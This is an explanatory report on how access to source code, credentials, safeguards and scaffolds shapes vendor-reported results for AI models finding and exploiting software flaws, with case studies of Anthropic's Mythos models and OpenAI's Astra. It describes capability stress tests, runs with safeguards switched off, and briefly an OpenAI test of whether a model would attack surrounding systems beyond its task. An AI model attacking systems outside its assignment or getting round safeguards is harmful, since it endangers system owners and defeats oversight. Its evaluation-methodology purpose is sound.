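# Vendor-reported AI hacking results and performance without inside knowledge of the target

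## What testers can see, and why it changes the result

AI developers and security companies publish figures on how well their language models find and exploit software flaws. These are vendor-reported results, meaning they come from a party that develops or sells the model or tool being tested. The results depend on what the model could see as well as on the model itself, though readers tend to take them as a measure of the model alone.

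Suppose an online shop has a flaw that lets one customer open another customer's orders. A model that has the shop's source code (the human-readable text of the program) can read the lines that handle orders and notice that a check is missing. A tester who has only the shop's public web page has to work out what the program does, guess where a check might be missing, and test that guess by looking at how the page responds. A success rate measured with the source code is therefore poor evidence of performance without it.

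Access to a live site can be more useful than access to its source code. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) says source code shows a site "the way a developer sees it", while the live site shows it "the way an attacker sees it". When Ziegler's company, XBOW, tested Mythos Preview, a model from the AI laboratory Anthropic, removing access to the live site hurt performance more than removing access to the code.

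### Basic terms

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could use. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008; US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) SP 800-115) includes weaknesses in procedures and internal controls as well as in systems. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability. A model can report a vulnerability that doesn't exist, so a validated finding is one that somebody has reproduced or turned into a working exploit.

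In a zero-day setting, testers tell the model nothing about the flaw beforehand, while in a one-day setting they give it the flaw's public description. Security professionals also use "zero-day" for a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, so a zero-day test does not always involve a zero-day flaw. XBOW's benchmark, for instance, consists of open-source applications frozen at a version with an already discovered flaw. Even without a hint from the tester, a model may have seen a description of such a flaw in training. In its announcement of Project Glasswing, Anthropic claims that Mythos Preview has identified thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, where "zero-day" describes the flaws rather than a test setting.

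Much of the published evidence comes from capture-the-flag tasks, in which a player scores by retrieving a hidden string, the flag, from a vulnerable server. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about the British government's AI institute, explains that these tasks are appealing because a computer can grade them by comparing two strings, and because public competitions supply a record of how human players did. However, players post their solutions online. The usual task also runs on a handful of Linux containers that can all reach one another, with few false trails, and hardly any tasks include good defensive monitoring.

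A cyber range is a simulated network in which a model can attempt a multi-step attack. Ghanem wants ranges to resemble the systems people worry about, with several operating systems, firewalls between machines and monitoring that an intruder might trigger. The model has to explore, backtrack and use what it learns in one part of the network in another. Success can mean achieving a real effect, such as getting data out, rather than only finding the string, as in a capture-the-flag task.

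A language model on its own only produces text. The scaffold, which some sources call a harness, is the software around it that supplies tools, memory and a working loop, and it can change a score a lot. In *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) ran thirteen open-source scaffolds on one benchmark with the same underlying model. Cruiser scored 42 and LuaN1aoAgent scored 83. Their scores rose to 57 and 90 after the researchers removed their external knowledge bases. Judging by the logs, the agents had retrieved material that did not fit the target and led them to wrong hypotheses.

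Safeguards are the refusals, filters and monitoring that a developer applies to the public version of a model. They complicate any test of that version, because a model can fail a task either by refusing it or by being unable to do it.

### What penetration testers mean by black, grey and white

Penetration testers imitate real attacks, with the owner's permission, to find ways around a system's security. Long before language models, they had terms for how much a tester knows about the target, and Peng and colleagues give the current usage. In white-box testing, the tester has complete prior knowledge, such as source code and architecture documents. In black-box testing, the tester knows nothing about the inside and works only through the interfaces the system exposes. Grey-box testing lies between the two, and testers often use it to imitate an insider with a legitimate account.

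Scarfone and colleagues distinguish white-box techniques, which analyse an application's source code directly, from black-box techniques, which work on the compiled program without the source. A grey-box test combines the two. Scarfone and colleagues consider white-box techniques more efficient and more cost-effective for finding flaws in custom applications, and note that most assessments of such applications use them because the code is usually available. However, reading the code misses defects in the interfaces between components and problems introduced during compiling, linking or configuration, so testers need black-box techniques to find those.

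The commercial testing firm Bureau Veritas makes a similar point to clients on its service page, *Black / Gray / Crystal Boxes*, which describes a black-box test as starting with only the target addresses. The firm says this test shows what an average attacker with limited time and resources could do, and warns that it typically uncovers "low hanging fruit".

AI has already changed how some human testers use source code. Ed Skoudis, president of the SANS Technology Institute, a security training organisation, writes on the SANS site that his team has tested with access to source code for fifteen years. The testers used to attack the running system first and consult the code when something behaved oddly. Writing in spring 2026, he says they reversed the order for some projects about fifteen months earlier. An AI agent now reads the code first, then builds exploits and launches them under human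 supervision. Skoudis reports that the team now commonly makes five critical findings on the first day, on systems that a skilled human had tested a year earlier. He does not separate the effect of the model from the effect of starting with the code, and SANS sells a course in the method. His account also doesn't include enough data to calculate a success rate.

Scarfone and colleagues also distinguish tests by starting point. External tests start outside the organisation's security perimeter, while in internal tests the assessor plays a trusted insider or an attacker who has already broken in. AI evaluators often call the internal starting point assumed compromise. Scarfone and colleagues advise that an organisation that wants both kinds should usually run the external test first, because assessors who have already seen the inside know things an adversary would not, which "would reduce the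 validity of the test".

Then there are the defenders. In an overt test the organisation's IT staff know about the exercise and consent to it. In a covert test only upper management knows. Covert testing is slower and more expensive, because the testers have to stay unnoticed, and it normally exploits only the most rudimentary flaws. In return it gives a better idea of everyday security, since nobody is on heightened alert. (The guide's other names for the two, "white hat" and "black hat" testing, have nothing to do with white-box and black-box.)

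Scarfone and colleagues list the Open Source Security Testing Methodology Manual (OSSTMM) among the widely used methodologies. It defines six test types by what the tester and the defenders each know. In the table, "channels" are ways to interact with a target, such as data networks, telephones or staff.

| Test type | What the tester knows in advance | What the defenders know in advance |
|---|---|---|
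| Blind | Nothing about defences, assets or channels | All details of the test |
| Double blind | Nothing about defences, assets or channels | Nothing about scope, channels or directions of attack |
| Gray box | Something about defences and assets, everything about channels | All details of the test |
| Double gray box | Something about defences and assets, everything about channels | Scope and time frame only |
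| Tandem | All details of the test | All details of the test |
| Reversal | Everything about processes and operational security | Nothing about what, how or when |

Testers have firm opinions about how much the auditor and the target should each know. Howe (2008), in the mailing-list message *Re: Penetration Testing Scheduling*, quotes Pete Herzog on the OSSTMM test types. Herzog considers a test thorough when the auditor knows what is being tested and the target knows nothing. He thinks the reverse is worst, because a test with an uninformed auditor and a forewarned target measures only the auditor's skill and the target's ability to avoid harm. Howe largely agrees, and would give the attacker nearly everything short of administrator credentials.

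That ranking suits a client who wants to learn about a network, but it does not carry over neatly to AI evaluation, where the auditor is being tested. Herzog's complaint that a blind test measures the tester's skill becomes a reason to run one if the question is how good the model is. The complaint about thoroughness still applies, because a model can find nothing in a blind test even when there is something to find. The defenders' column often has no counterpart, because a capture-the-flag server usually has nobody watching it, which is different from having staff who do not know about the test.

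### The parts of access

Access to a target has several parts, and testers may get a lot of one and little of another. It therefore doesn't fit on the single scale that the terms "black-box", "grey-box" and "white-box" suggest.

- Information covers source code, documentation, network diagrams and any description of the flaw.
- Credentials are the accounts a tester receives. In the internal tests that Scarfone and colleagues describe, these are normally those of a general user but can go all the way up to an administrator's.
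- Network position is where the tester starts: on the public internet, on the internal network, or on a machine that the attacker supposedly controls already.
- A running copy lets the tester experiment, fail and try again without touching the real target.

Testers who have the source code can also rehearse an attack on a local copy. In a SANS demonstration on DataEase, an open-source program of about 1.7 million lines, a model extracted the code it suspected and built a small working imitation of it in about a minute. The team tested the exploit against local code before using it on an actual target system. An attacker facing a closed company service may have no way to rehearse like that. DataEase's code is public, so anyone can rehearse against it, and calling that code "inside information" is slightly misleading.

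The DataEase demonstration gave the model more information about its target than UK AISI's ranges do, but the ranges give the model a better starting position. In the demonstration, the model had the complete source code and a place to practise, and its exploit needed no login. Ghanem told his audience that in the ranges, the model starts with initial access to the network, because attackers have many ways to get it and the institute wants to know what happens next. That access is a large advantage, but the model still has to discover the network's layout for itself.

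One test gives more access than another overall only if it gives at least as much in every part and more in at least one. When each gives more in a different part, neither gives "higher" access overall, and calling both grey-box hides the difference. The names also vary between sources. In the OSSTMM, "white box" is another name for the double gray box test, in which the tester has only limited knowledge of the defences. Bureau Veritas uses "crystal box" to mean white-box, but in the OSSTMM it means the tandem test. Listing what the tester received is therefore safer than relying on these names.

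The access gap is the difference in success rate on the same tasks between two access levels, with everything else held equal. In an invented example, a model solves 60 of 100 tasks with source code and 35 of the same 100 without it, so the access gap for source code is 25 percentage points. That gap would not predict the effect of taking away a password or a foothold in the network. The gap also depends on the number of attempts. Evaluators often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Comparing one attempt with source code to ten without it would mix the effect of access with the effect of extra attempts.

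### Access to the target and access to the model

Researchers who write about AI audits use the same colour terms to describe access to the AI model being audited. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) takes the terms from security and software testing. With black-box access, an auditor can send the model inputs and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access is full access to the model, including its weights (the numbers that training produces) and the ability to train it further. The paper adds an "outside-the-box" category for contextual material such as documentation, training data and the developer's internal test results. It also puts source code in this category, whereas in penetration testing, access to source code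 is what makes a test white-box.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as typical of most current third-party evaluations, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as the least an audit should require. Both statements are about access to the model rather than to the software it attacks. An institute can query an unreleased model through an interface, without seeing its weights, and give that model a target's full source code. The evaluation is then black-box with respect to the model and white-box with respect to the target. A laboratory can do the opposite by testing its own model, to which it has complete access, on a target that the model sees only from outside.

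Evaluators' access to a model affects how much of its ability a test brings out. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides this access into access to the model itself, information about the model, and time. Evaluators who get nothing before release must use the commercial version, where safeguards can hide the model's full ability and usage limits can leave too few runs for a statistically sound result. A version without refusals helps, and a developer can provide one without revealing any internals. The model's written reasoning also helps, because evaluators can use it to tell a refusal from a failure. Time is often short. Charnock and colleagues note that UK AISI and Apollo, an evaluation organisation, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They propose three levels of evaluator access, AL1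 to AL3. These levels grade access to the model, whereas "access level" in this report describes the target.

Success rates tend to be higher when testers have generous access to the target and lower when they have poor access to the model. An outside evaluator can therefore publish a lower number than the laboratory did on the same tasks, even if neither made a mistake.

### Who publishes the figures

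AI laboratories have commercial reasons to want high figures. Anthropic's Glasswing page claims the thousands of zero-days and also lists the price participants pay to use the model, $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text). By August 2026, Anthropic was offering the successor model inside its own security product, according to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). But laboratories can also benefit from low figures. Charnock and colleagues observe that AI companies increasingly use external evaluations to show governments and other stakeholders that a model is safe enough to release. Weak hacking results serve that purpose better. Whether a laboratory favors high or low figures probably depends on the document.

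A vendor's figures can be accurate even when it has an interest in the outcome, and outsiders can check some of the work. Anthropic ran its own models on ExploitBench, a set of 41 environments built around known flaws, then gave all results and transcripts to the benchmark's authors, who verified them. This check helps guard against miscounting, but the results are still not evidence of how the models perform on unknown flaws.

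Security companies have a more complicated stake, because a strong model makes their tools look powerful but a model that needs no tools would threaten their business. XBOW, which sells tests of live sites, received early access to Mythos Preview at Anthropic's invitation. Ziegler found the model excellent at reading code, concluded that live-site work also needs the right tooling, and wrote openly that providing it is "the XBOW value proposition". Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview*, which covers more than 500 hours of testing that included white-box source code analysis, similarly concludes that the model will not run a security programme alone but strengthens one when paired with the right harness and expert oversight. Both conclusions may well be right, but they are also what these companies would have hoped to find. Trade coverage can drop the qualification about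 tooling, as when SecurityWeek reported XBOW's evaluation with the sentence "Anthropic's primary claim is confirmed".

Contractors who are paid to evaluate models are harder to classify. Charnock and colleagues argue that external reviewers have no clear conflict of interest, and that stable outside access prevents a developer from showing only its best runs. That seems too generous when the developer pays for the work or decides who gets early access next time. Such a contractor has some reason to avoid embarrassing the client, which could bias the reported figure up or down, depending on what the client wants to show.

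Government institutes do not sell models or testing tools. Ghanem says UK AISI aims to inform regulation and large policy decisions, and to find out which defences would help against current models. An institute with those aims has reason to choose targets that matter to national security and starting positions that expose danger early, so its figure may come from a test deliberately made favourable to the model. Because it studies risk, it also has some interest in finding it. Institutes still depend on developers for access to models. Ghanem says UK AISI relied on automated tests early on largely because it had only a short time with each model before release.

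## Recording the conditions behind a published claim

A reader can ask the same questions about how the test worked for any of these publishers' figures. Developers usually describe their tests in a launch post, which announces the model, and a system card, which covers its test results and risks at greater length. An important condition may appear in the main text, in a footnote or under a chart in either document, and one document often covers several tests with different conditions. It is best to take one number at a time, note which version of the model produced it, and write down the following in the developer's own words.

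1. The target: which software, which version, and how the testers chose it.
2. The information supplied: source code, documentation, a description of the flaw, the patch that fixed it, or an input that makes the program crash.
3. The starting position: on the public internet, in an ordinary user account, or in a container (an isolated software environment) that already holds the program.
4. The defences that the testers left on and those that they switched off, including any people watching for an intruder.
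5. The scaffold, with any automatic prompts that tell the model to keep trying.
6. The budget in attempts, time, tokens or money.
7. The human help that the model got after the first prompt.
8. The safeguards on the version of the model under test.
9. The rule for success, including any partial credit and who or what applied the rule.

The condition recorded in the first entry can change a success rate several times over. OSS-Fuzz is a Google project that feeds random data into open-source programs to make them crash, and Anthropic uses programs from it as a test. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the technical post that accompanied the model's launch in April, describes one run on each of roughly 7,000 entry points into these programs. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes in the two mildest grades, a handful in the middle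 grades and ten complete hijacks of a program's control flow, for a crash rate of about 9%. In June, in the system card for the successor model Mythos 5, Anthropic put Mythos Preview's crash rate at 76.7%, but that test used only about 830 entry points, all with known crashing inputs. That is about 640 crashes, close to the April total, so most of the increase probably comes from dropping entry points where there may have been nothing to find.

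The exact version of the model matters for the same reason. Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), examined a public disagreement over whether Mythos Preview was better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Some evaluators had tested an early internal version of Mythos Preview, which was very close to GPT-5.5, while others had tested the much stronger version that Anthropic released to its partners in April.

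### Anthropic's April 2026 claims for Mythos Preview

Carlini and colleagues report a search for unknown flaws in open-source software and a test on flaws that Anthropic had already found in the Firefox 147 browser. Their post and Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview together describe most of the conditions for each.

| Condition | Search for unknown flaws | Firefox 147 test |
|---|---|---|
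| Target | Open-source projects such as OpenBSD and FFmpeg | Firefox's JavaScript engine, with flaws that version 148 fixed |
| Information | Source code and a running copy, no description of a flaw | 50 categories of crash, with crashes that Claude Opus 4.6 had found |
| Starting position | In a container with the program, cut off from the internet | In a container with the engine |
| Defences | All on, for the exploits of new flaws | No process sandbox or other layered browser defences |
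| Scaffold | Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent | Not named |
| Budget | For OpenBSD, about 1,000 runs at under $20,000 in total | 250 trials, five per category; time and tokens not stated |
| Human help | None after the first prompt, in almost all cases | None described |
| Safeguards | Not stated | Not stated |
| Success | A flaw that survives checks by software, a second model run and, for the most severe, human reviewers | Full credit for running code outside JavaScript's limits, half for a controlled crash |

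In a typical run, the model reads the code, guesses where a flaw might be and runs the program to test the guess. It then either writes a bug report with a working demonstration or states that it found nothing. The prompt is essentially a request to find a vulnerability. To stop hundreds of copies of the model from finding the same flaw, the team asked the model to rank the files by how likely they were to contain something interesting, then assigned each copy a different file.

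In this zero-day setting, the model had white-box access and a private copy of the program that it could alter to see what went wrong. The results are good evidence of what a software maker could find in its own code, or what an attacker could find in someone else's open-source code, but weaker evidence about a company's closed web service.

The budget entry should record the cost of the whole search. The run that found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, cost under $50. Carlini and colleagues point out that this figure only makes sense in hindsight, because nobody could tell beforehand which of the search's thousand runs would succeed.

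Other results in the post need separate records. For closed-source software, the team had the model reconstruct plausible source code from the compiled program, then gave it both versions and repeated the search offline. Carlini and colleagues say this turned up flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems, but give no success rate. The model can work without the original source code, though it still had a complete copy of each program to study.

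The attacker's starting position also varies within the post. The model found flaws in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) that an attacker could trigger from another machine, but after several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of them. Its successful Linux exploits started from an ordinary user account on the same machine. Its exploit for FreeBSD, another operating system, needed no account and worked over the internet. The phrase "all defenses enabled" is less informative for that exploit because, as Carlini and colleagues explain, the usual protections against this type of flaw happened not to apply in that part of FreeBSD's code.

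The amount of human help also varies. The model produced the FreeBSD exploit alone after the first request. For several browsers, the model found the flaws and combined them into a first exploit by itself, and the team then worked with it to make the result more severe. One of these efforts produced a web page that could give an attacker write access to the operating system's kernel. This is more serious than any result in the Firefox 147 test, but it involved human help, and the post doesn't report how many attempts failed.

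The team also gave the model a list of 100 known Linux flaws. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable, and more than half of its attempts on those succeeded. As a share of the full list, the success rate could be as low as 21%. In a few cases the model referred to exploitation guides that others had published.

#### Firefox 147 with and without two bugs

The Firefox 147 test measures exploitation, since the model starts from crashes that somebody else has found. The target is a test program that imitates the part of Firefox that handles a web page, without the sandbox that normally confines that part. Carlini and colleagues mention this in a footnote. In an earlier post about the same work with Opus 4.6, Anthropic stated in the main text that the exploit only worked in an environment where testers had deliberately removed some browser security features.

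The launch post reports 181 working exploits and 29 cases of partial control by Mythos Preview. The system card gives the number of trials, 250, and reports that almost every successful run used the same two bugs, even when the prompt told the model to start from a different category of crash. Anthropic therefore ran the test again without crashes from those two bugs. The card shows the rates in charts, which *Firefox 147*, a third-party web page about the test, transcribes as follows.

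| Model | Full exploit, all bugs | Full exploit, two bugs removed | Full or partial, all bugs | Full or partial, two bugs removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 0% | 0.8% | 4.4% | 12.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.8% | about 0% | 15.2% | 7.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 72.4% | 4.4% | 84.0% | 85.2% |

Mythos Preview's rates with all bugs present agree with the launch post, since 181 of 250 is 72.4% and 210 of 250 is 84.0%. Anthropic's text contains no similar check for the rates without the two bugs, so anyone relying on the 4.4% should compare it with the card's chart.

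If the transcription is right, removing two bugs cut the rate of full exploits from nearly three in four to fewer than one in twenty. The combined rate for full and partial success barely changed, because a controlled crash still earned half credit. Someone who quoted only the combined figure could conclude that the two bugs made no difference.

The 72.4% is still informative, because an attacker with fifty crashes to choose from would also look for the easiest one, and Anthropic made that choice part of the task. Mythos Preview reliably made the choice and then completed the exploit, while Opus 4.6 almost never did. But the 250 trials are mostly repeated successes on two problems, so they are little evidence of how the model would perform on a program that has no bug as convenient. The 4.4% is a better guide for that case, though it too comes from a small number of bugs. Across both versions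 of the test, Anthropic counts four distinct bugs that Mythos Preview turned into code execution, against one for Opus 4.6.

Sonnet 4.6 did better after the two bugs were removed. Anthropic read a few transcripts and suspects that the model had identified these bugs as promising but could not turn them into anything useful, and that it explored the other bugs more thoroughly without them. The score depends on which bugs are in the set, and removing the easiest ones doesn't always lower it.

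Anthropic has kept using the test. In June, it reported 70.8% for Mythos Preview, slightly below April's 72.4%, and 88.4% for Mythos 5. The September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1 reports 245 full exploits in 250 trials, or 98.0%. Neither the June nor the September card describes a run without the two bugs, so the rise from 72.4% to 98.0% could come largely from the models exploiting the same two bugs more consistently.

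### OpenAI's claims for Astra

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for grading dangerous capabilities. It set out the evidence in *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026).

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, whose 41 known flaws all come from V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built an internal version with 20 serious V8 flaws that became public more recently. It reports that Astra achieved arbitrary code execution (running any code the attacker chooses) at much higher rates than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, using far fewer output tokens. OpenAI also describes expert-led assessments in which Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and built working exploits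 for both.

OpenAI notes that its benchmark results reflect Astra "with Daybreak Blue access, not the default production configuration". Daybreak Blue is restricted access for defensive security work. At publication, OpenAI planned to open the advanced capabilities first to a small group of testers and then to Daybreak Blue users. Ordinary customers would get a model that, in OpenAI's tests, refused 91.5% of requests designed to get round its cyber restrictions. The benchmark results therefore do not show what those customers could do with Astra. They come closer to showing what the model can do without restrictions, though OpenAI does not list the safeguards that remain active under Daybreak Blue.

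The same post covers a second configuration, in which OpenAI tested whether Astra would attack surrounding systems instead of solving its assigned task. OpenAI describes those results as behaviour without cyber safeguards, so a single safeguards entry for the whole post would be wrong for at least one of the tests.

Most of the remaining entries are blank. OpenAI does not name the scaffold, give the number of attempts, or say whether the 20 newer flaws came with the same information and protections as the original 41. It also does not say which ExploitBench measure produced the 100%. The benchmark awards up to 16 capability flags for each flaw, from triggering it to full code execution. In Anthropic's June results, Mythos 5 averaged 10.75 flags per trial, or 67% of the maximum, and scored 78% on a second measure, which counts flags across three trials. Astra's 100% could mean that it succeeded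 on every trial, or that OpenAI counted the best of several attempts at each flaw.

The expert-led work had the hardest target, because the browser exploit escaped the sandbox that the Firefox 147 test leaves out, but its record of human help is the weakest. That help matters because one of the two alternative conditions for OpenAI's Critical threshold requires a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems "without human intervention". OpenAI doesn't explain in its post what the experts did during the assessments, how many systems they tried or how often Astra failed. It promised more detail in the system card at launch.

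The safeguards entry can matter more than any other when a company sells two versions of one model. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 to the general public as Fable 5, with extra filters. During ExploitBench, those filters flagged 407 of 410 runs. On most interfaces, a flagged request goes to the older Opus 4.8, and Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. In the Firefox 147 test, Opus 4.8 produced full exploits in 8.8% of trials, while Mythos 5 with its safeguards off produced them in 88.4%.

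### What the common benchmarks supply

Launch posts often give a benchmark's name and a score but not the test conditions. Epoch AI's appendix lists most of these conditions for the benchmarks below. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) and Anthropic's system cards supply several of the missing ones.

| Benchmark | Target | What the model receives | Protections | Success |
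|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 1,507 past flaws in open-source software | A high-level description of the flaw | Not stated | A crash that does not occur in the patched version |
| ExploitGym | 898 past flaws in open-source programs, V8 and the Linux kernel | Vulnerable source code, a description, an input that triggers the flaw, the compiled program and a running target | Off in the standard run | Code execution through the intended flaw, with a secret string as proof |
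| ExploitBench | 41 past flaws in V8 | A vulnerable build and the patch | On, including V8's sandbox and randomised memory addresses | Up to 16 capabilities, ending in arbitrary code execution |
| CVE-Bench, as OpenAI runs it | 34 web applications with known flaws | Neither source code nor a description of the flaw | Not stated | Any one of eight outcomes, such as reading files or gaining privileges |
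| Cybench | 40 capture-the-flag tasks from four competitions | The task, with no guidance in the scores Epoch AI uses | Not stated | Retrieving the flag |

CyberGym, ExploitGym and ExploitBench are all one-day settings, but they differ in how much information the model gets. A model given only a high-level description has to locate the flaw itself. A patch shows which lines the developers changed, and with an input that triggers the flaw, the model doesn't have to work out how to reach it. Epoch AI lists a description for ExploitBench, but Cheng and colleagues list the patch. The table follows Cheng and colleagues because they ran the benchmark in collaboration with the researchers who built it.

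OpenAI's version of CVE-Bench is the closest of the five to an outsider's view, and it shows that not all of the results that the laboratories publish come from tests with inside information. The model has to find and exploit a flaw in a web application without its source code or any hint of what is wrong. However, the flaws are public, and Epoch AI uses only the results that OpenAI labels "browsing". If that label means the model could search the web during the test, it might have been able to look a flaw up.

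Readers cannot predict scores from the protections column alone. Mythos Preview achieved code execution through the intended flaw on 157 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, about 17%, with the standard protections off. On ExploitBench, with protections on, it achieved arbitrary code execution on 21 of 41 flaws, about 51%. The benchmarks also differ in which flaws they include and the budget they give the model. ExploitBench includes only flaws that researchers know or strongly suspect to allow code execution. ExploitGym has no such filter, and its creators told Epoch AI that perhaps 60 to 70% of its flaws allow code execution in the standard run. An ExploitGym run stops after two hours, while the ExploitBench figure combines six trials per flaw, each with up to 300 turns.

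Scaffolds also affect these scores. Only Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution on the standard ExploitBench scaffold, though one competitor did so on two flaws with a proprietary scaffold. Half of the standard trials also include automatic prompts that encourage a model to use its remaining turns. In the September card, Mythos 5.1 averaged 11.80 flags without these prompts and 12.61 with them.

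#### A single score for many conditions

Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, including all five in the table, into one score per model, the Cyber-ECI. The released version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

The index is useful for comparing models if each benchmark treated them alike, but it cannot show how a model performs at any particular access level because it mixes nearly all of them. CVE-Bench gives the model no description or source code, ExploitGym gives it both, and the number of attempts behind a score ranges from one to sixteen. Epoch AI attributes much of Mythos Preview's lead to ExploitGym, ExploitBench, UK AISI's cyber ranges and SCONE-Bench, an Anthropic test on smart contracts (programs that control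 cryptocurrency). Each of these gives the model a known flaw, a place inside the network or the contract's code. The seven-month lead therefore comes mainly from tests with generous access, and it does not show how far ahead the model would be from outside.

Epoch AI finds a clear advance in exploit development but is unsure how much better Mythos Preview is at finding flaws on a fixed budget, partly because spending on the search for flaws rose sharply at the same time.

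### When a condition is missing

A condition that the developer does not state should be marked "not stated" rather than filled in with the benchmark's usual setting, because developers change those settings. OpenAI uses 34 of the 40 applications in CVE-Bench, and Anthropic ran 35 of the 40 Cybench tasks because of infrastructure limits.

The next place to look is the developer's other documents, which is where the 250 trials behind the launch post's 181 exploits are reported. Later documents can also revise earlier numbers. The Mythos Preview card lists a CyberGym score of 67% for Opus 4.6, but Epoch AI uses 74% for the same model, following a note in Anthropic's card for Opus 4.7. A record should therefore include the document's date, and a comparison between two models should take both scores from the same document where possible.

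If the documents don't settle a question, the people who ran the test may be able to answer it. Epoch AI asked Irregular, the developer of CyScenarioBench, whether scores from different laboratories were comparable, and Irregular confirmed that they were. Epoch AI could not confirm any further details about XBOW's internal web benchmark, and it notes this next to the benchmark's entry in its appendix.

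If there is no answer, a reader can evaluate the claim under each plausible reading. If the conclusion is the same under all of them, the reader doesn't need the missing condition. Epoch AI did this with ExploitGym, where nobody knows exactly how many of the flaws are exploitable. It assumed the highest achievable score was 65%, then tried other values and found that its results didn't depend on the choice as long as the ceiling was at least 50%.

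Where it does make a difference, the cautious assumption depends on the decision. A company considering a testing tool should assume that the model had any help the vendor doesn't rule out. Someone deciding whether a model is safe to release should instead be suspicious of a low score, because a short budget, a poor scaffold or active safeguards may have held the model back.

Anthropic's September card reports ExploitGym results for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 with limits of two and six hours. It explains that testers can run each task with the standard protections on or off, but does not state which setting Anthropic used. If both models were tested with the same setting, the comparison between them holds whichever it was. However, the scores are not evidence of success against protected software until Anthropic confirms that the protections were on.

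## Deciding which access level answers the question

Whether a test result is overstated depends on what the reader wants to use it for, even when the test's conditions are fully recorded. The invented model from earlier solves 60 of 100 tasks with source code and 35 without it. For a software maker who wants to know what the model would find in the maker's own code, 60% is the right figure. For a bank that wants to know how the model would do against its closed web service, 60% is too high and 35% is closer. A developer who cites 35% as evidence of safety understates the danger to every program whose code is public.

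### Three users and the access each one needs

A developer deciding whether to release a model, or a regulator checking that decision, usually asks whether the model has crossed a danger threshold. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer could argue that it has not, based on inability, the claim that the model cannot do the dangerous thing even with no safeguards. The evaluator picks an attacker, a method and a target, such as a person without technical skills who wants to exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The evaluator then uses capture-the-flag tasks as a proxy for that scenario and measures whether the model helps that person perform as well as a more skilled attacker.

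This argument depends on the model failing, so the failure has to be convincing. A model that fails without source code might have succeeded with it. The developer therefore needs to test the model with safeguards off and as much access as the attackers in question could plausibly get. Goemans and colleagues apply similar reasoning to how hard evaluators try to bring out the model's abilities. A light attempt may be enough if the worry is an unskilled attacker. For a sophisticated one, evaluators should keep improving the prompts, tools and extra training until further work makes little difference. Goemans and colleagues also warn that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to choose tasks the model does badly on.

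A company buying an AI penetration tester wants it to find flaws that the company can then fix. *CHECK penetration testing*, a page from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares a penetration test to a health check. By that comparison, withholding information from the tester is like hiding symptoms from a doctor. If the company will hand over source code and accounts, a published score from a test with the same access is not overstated for this buyer, but that score is little help if the company will supply only a web address. A trial should give the tool the same access it will have under the contract, preferably on the company's own systems.

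A buyer who gives the tool source code should also give it a running copy of the software, because reading code misses configuration faults. The buyer also needs a score for the whole product, since a score for the bare model leaves out the scaffold the vendor is selling. The test needs active defenders only if the buyer also wants to know whether its staff would notice an intruder.

A security team estimating the threat from outsiders should give the model what outsiders have, which is seldom a pure black-box view. Anyone can download the source code of the open-source programs a company runs, but outsiders usually don't know how the company has configured them and haven't seen the code of its in-house systems. The test should start from the internet, with the defences running and people responding to alarms. A second test should start with a stolen employee password.

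### The case for a favourable test

Developers and regulators have a good argument for generous conditions, and it applies to some extent to everyone else:

1. Attackers can read the source code of open-source software.
2. They may steal closed source code or reconstruct it from the compiled program.
3. They can try again after a failure.
4. They will improve their scaffolds.
5. A model that fails with all these advantages would therefore also fail against a real target, so the favourable test gives an upper bound.

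Attackers can read open-source code, so white-box access was realistic in Anthropic's search of OpenBSD and FFmpeg. But an attacker who has read all of a web server's code may still not know which version a company runs, which options its administrators changed or what firewall protects it. Outsiders know even less about a payroll system that the company wrote for itself, because they can't read its code.

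Reconstruction needs a compiled copy of the program, and Anthropic's account of its closed-source searches does not establish how often the method works. Booz Allen, an American consulting firm that works on defence and national security, describes tests on compiled software without source code in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026). The report says that models across the test group had near-perfect scores on a small program with a planted flaw, but that all nine frontier models in one group scored zero on a real, unknown flaw in a large software library. The same paragraph credits Anthropic's frontier models with finding the library flaw and Mythos 5 with understanding it well enough to exploit it.

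The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* points out that the report never reconciles these statements. The near-perfect scores also seem to conflict with the report's table, where eight of 18 models scored zero on vulnerability research. Finding a subtle flaw in a large compiled program was evidently hard for most models. But Booz Allen did not publish results for the same task with source code, so readers cannot tell how much of the difficulty came from the missing code.

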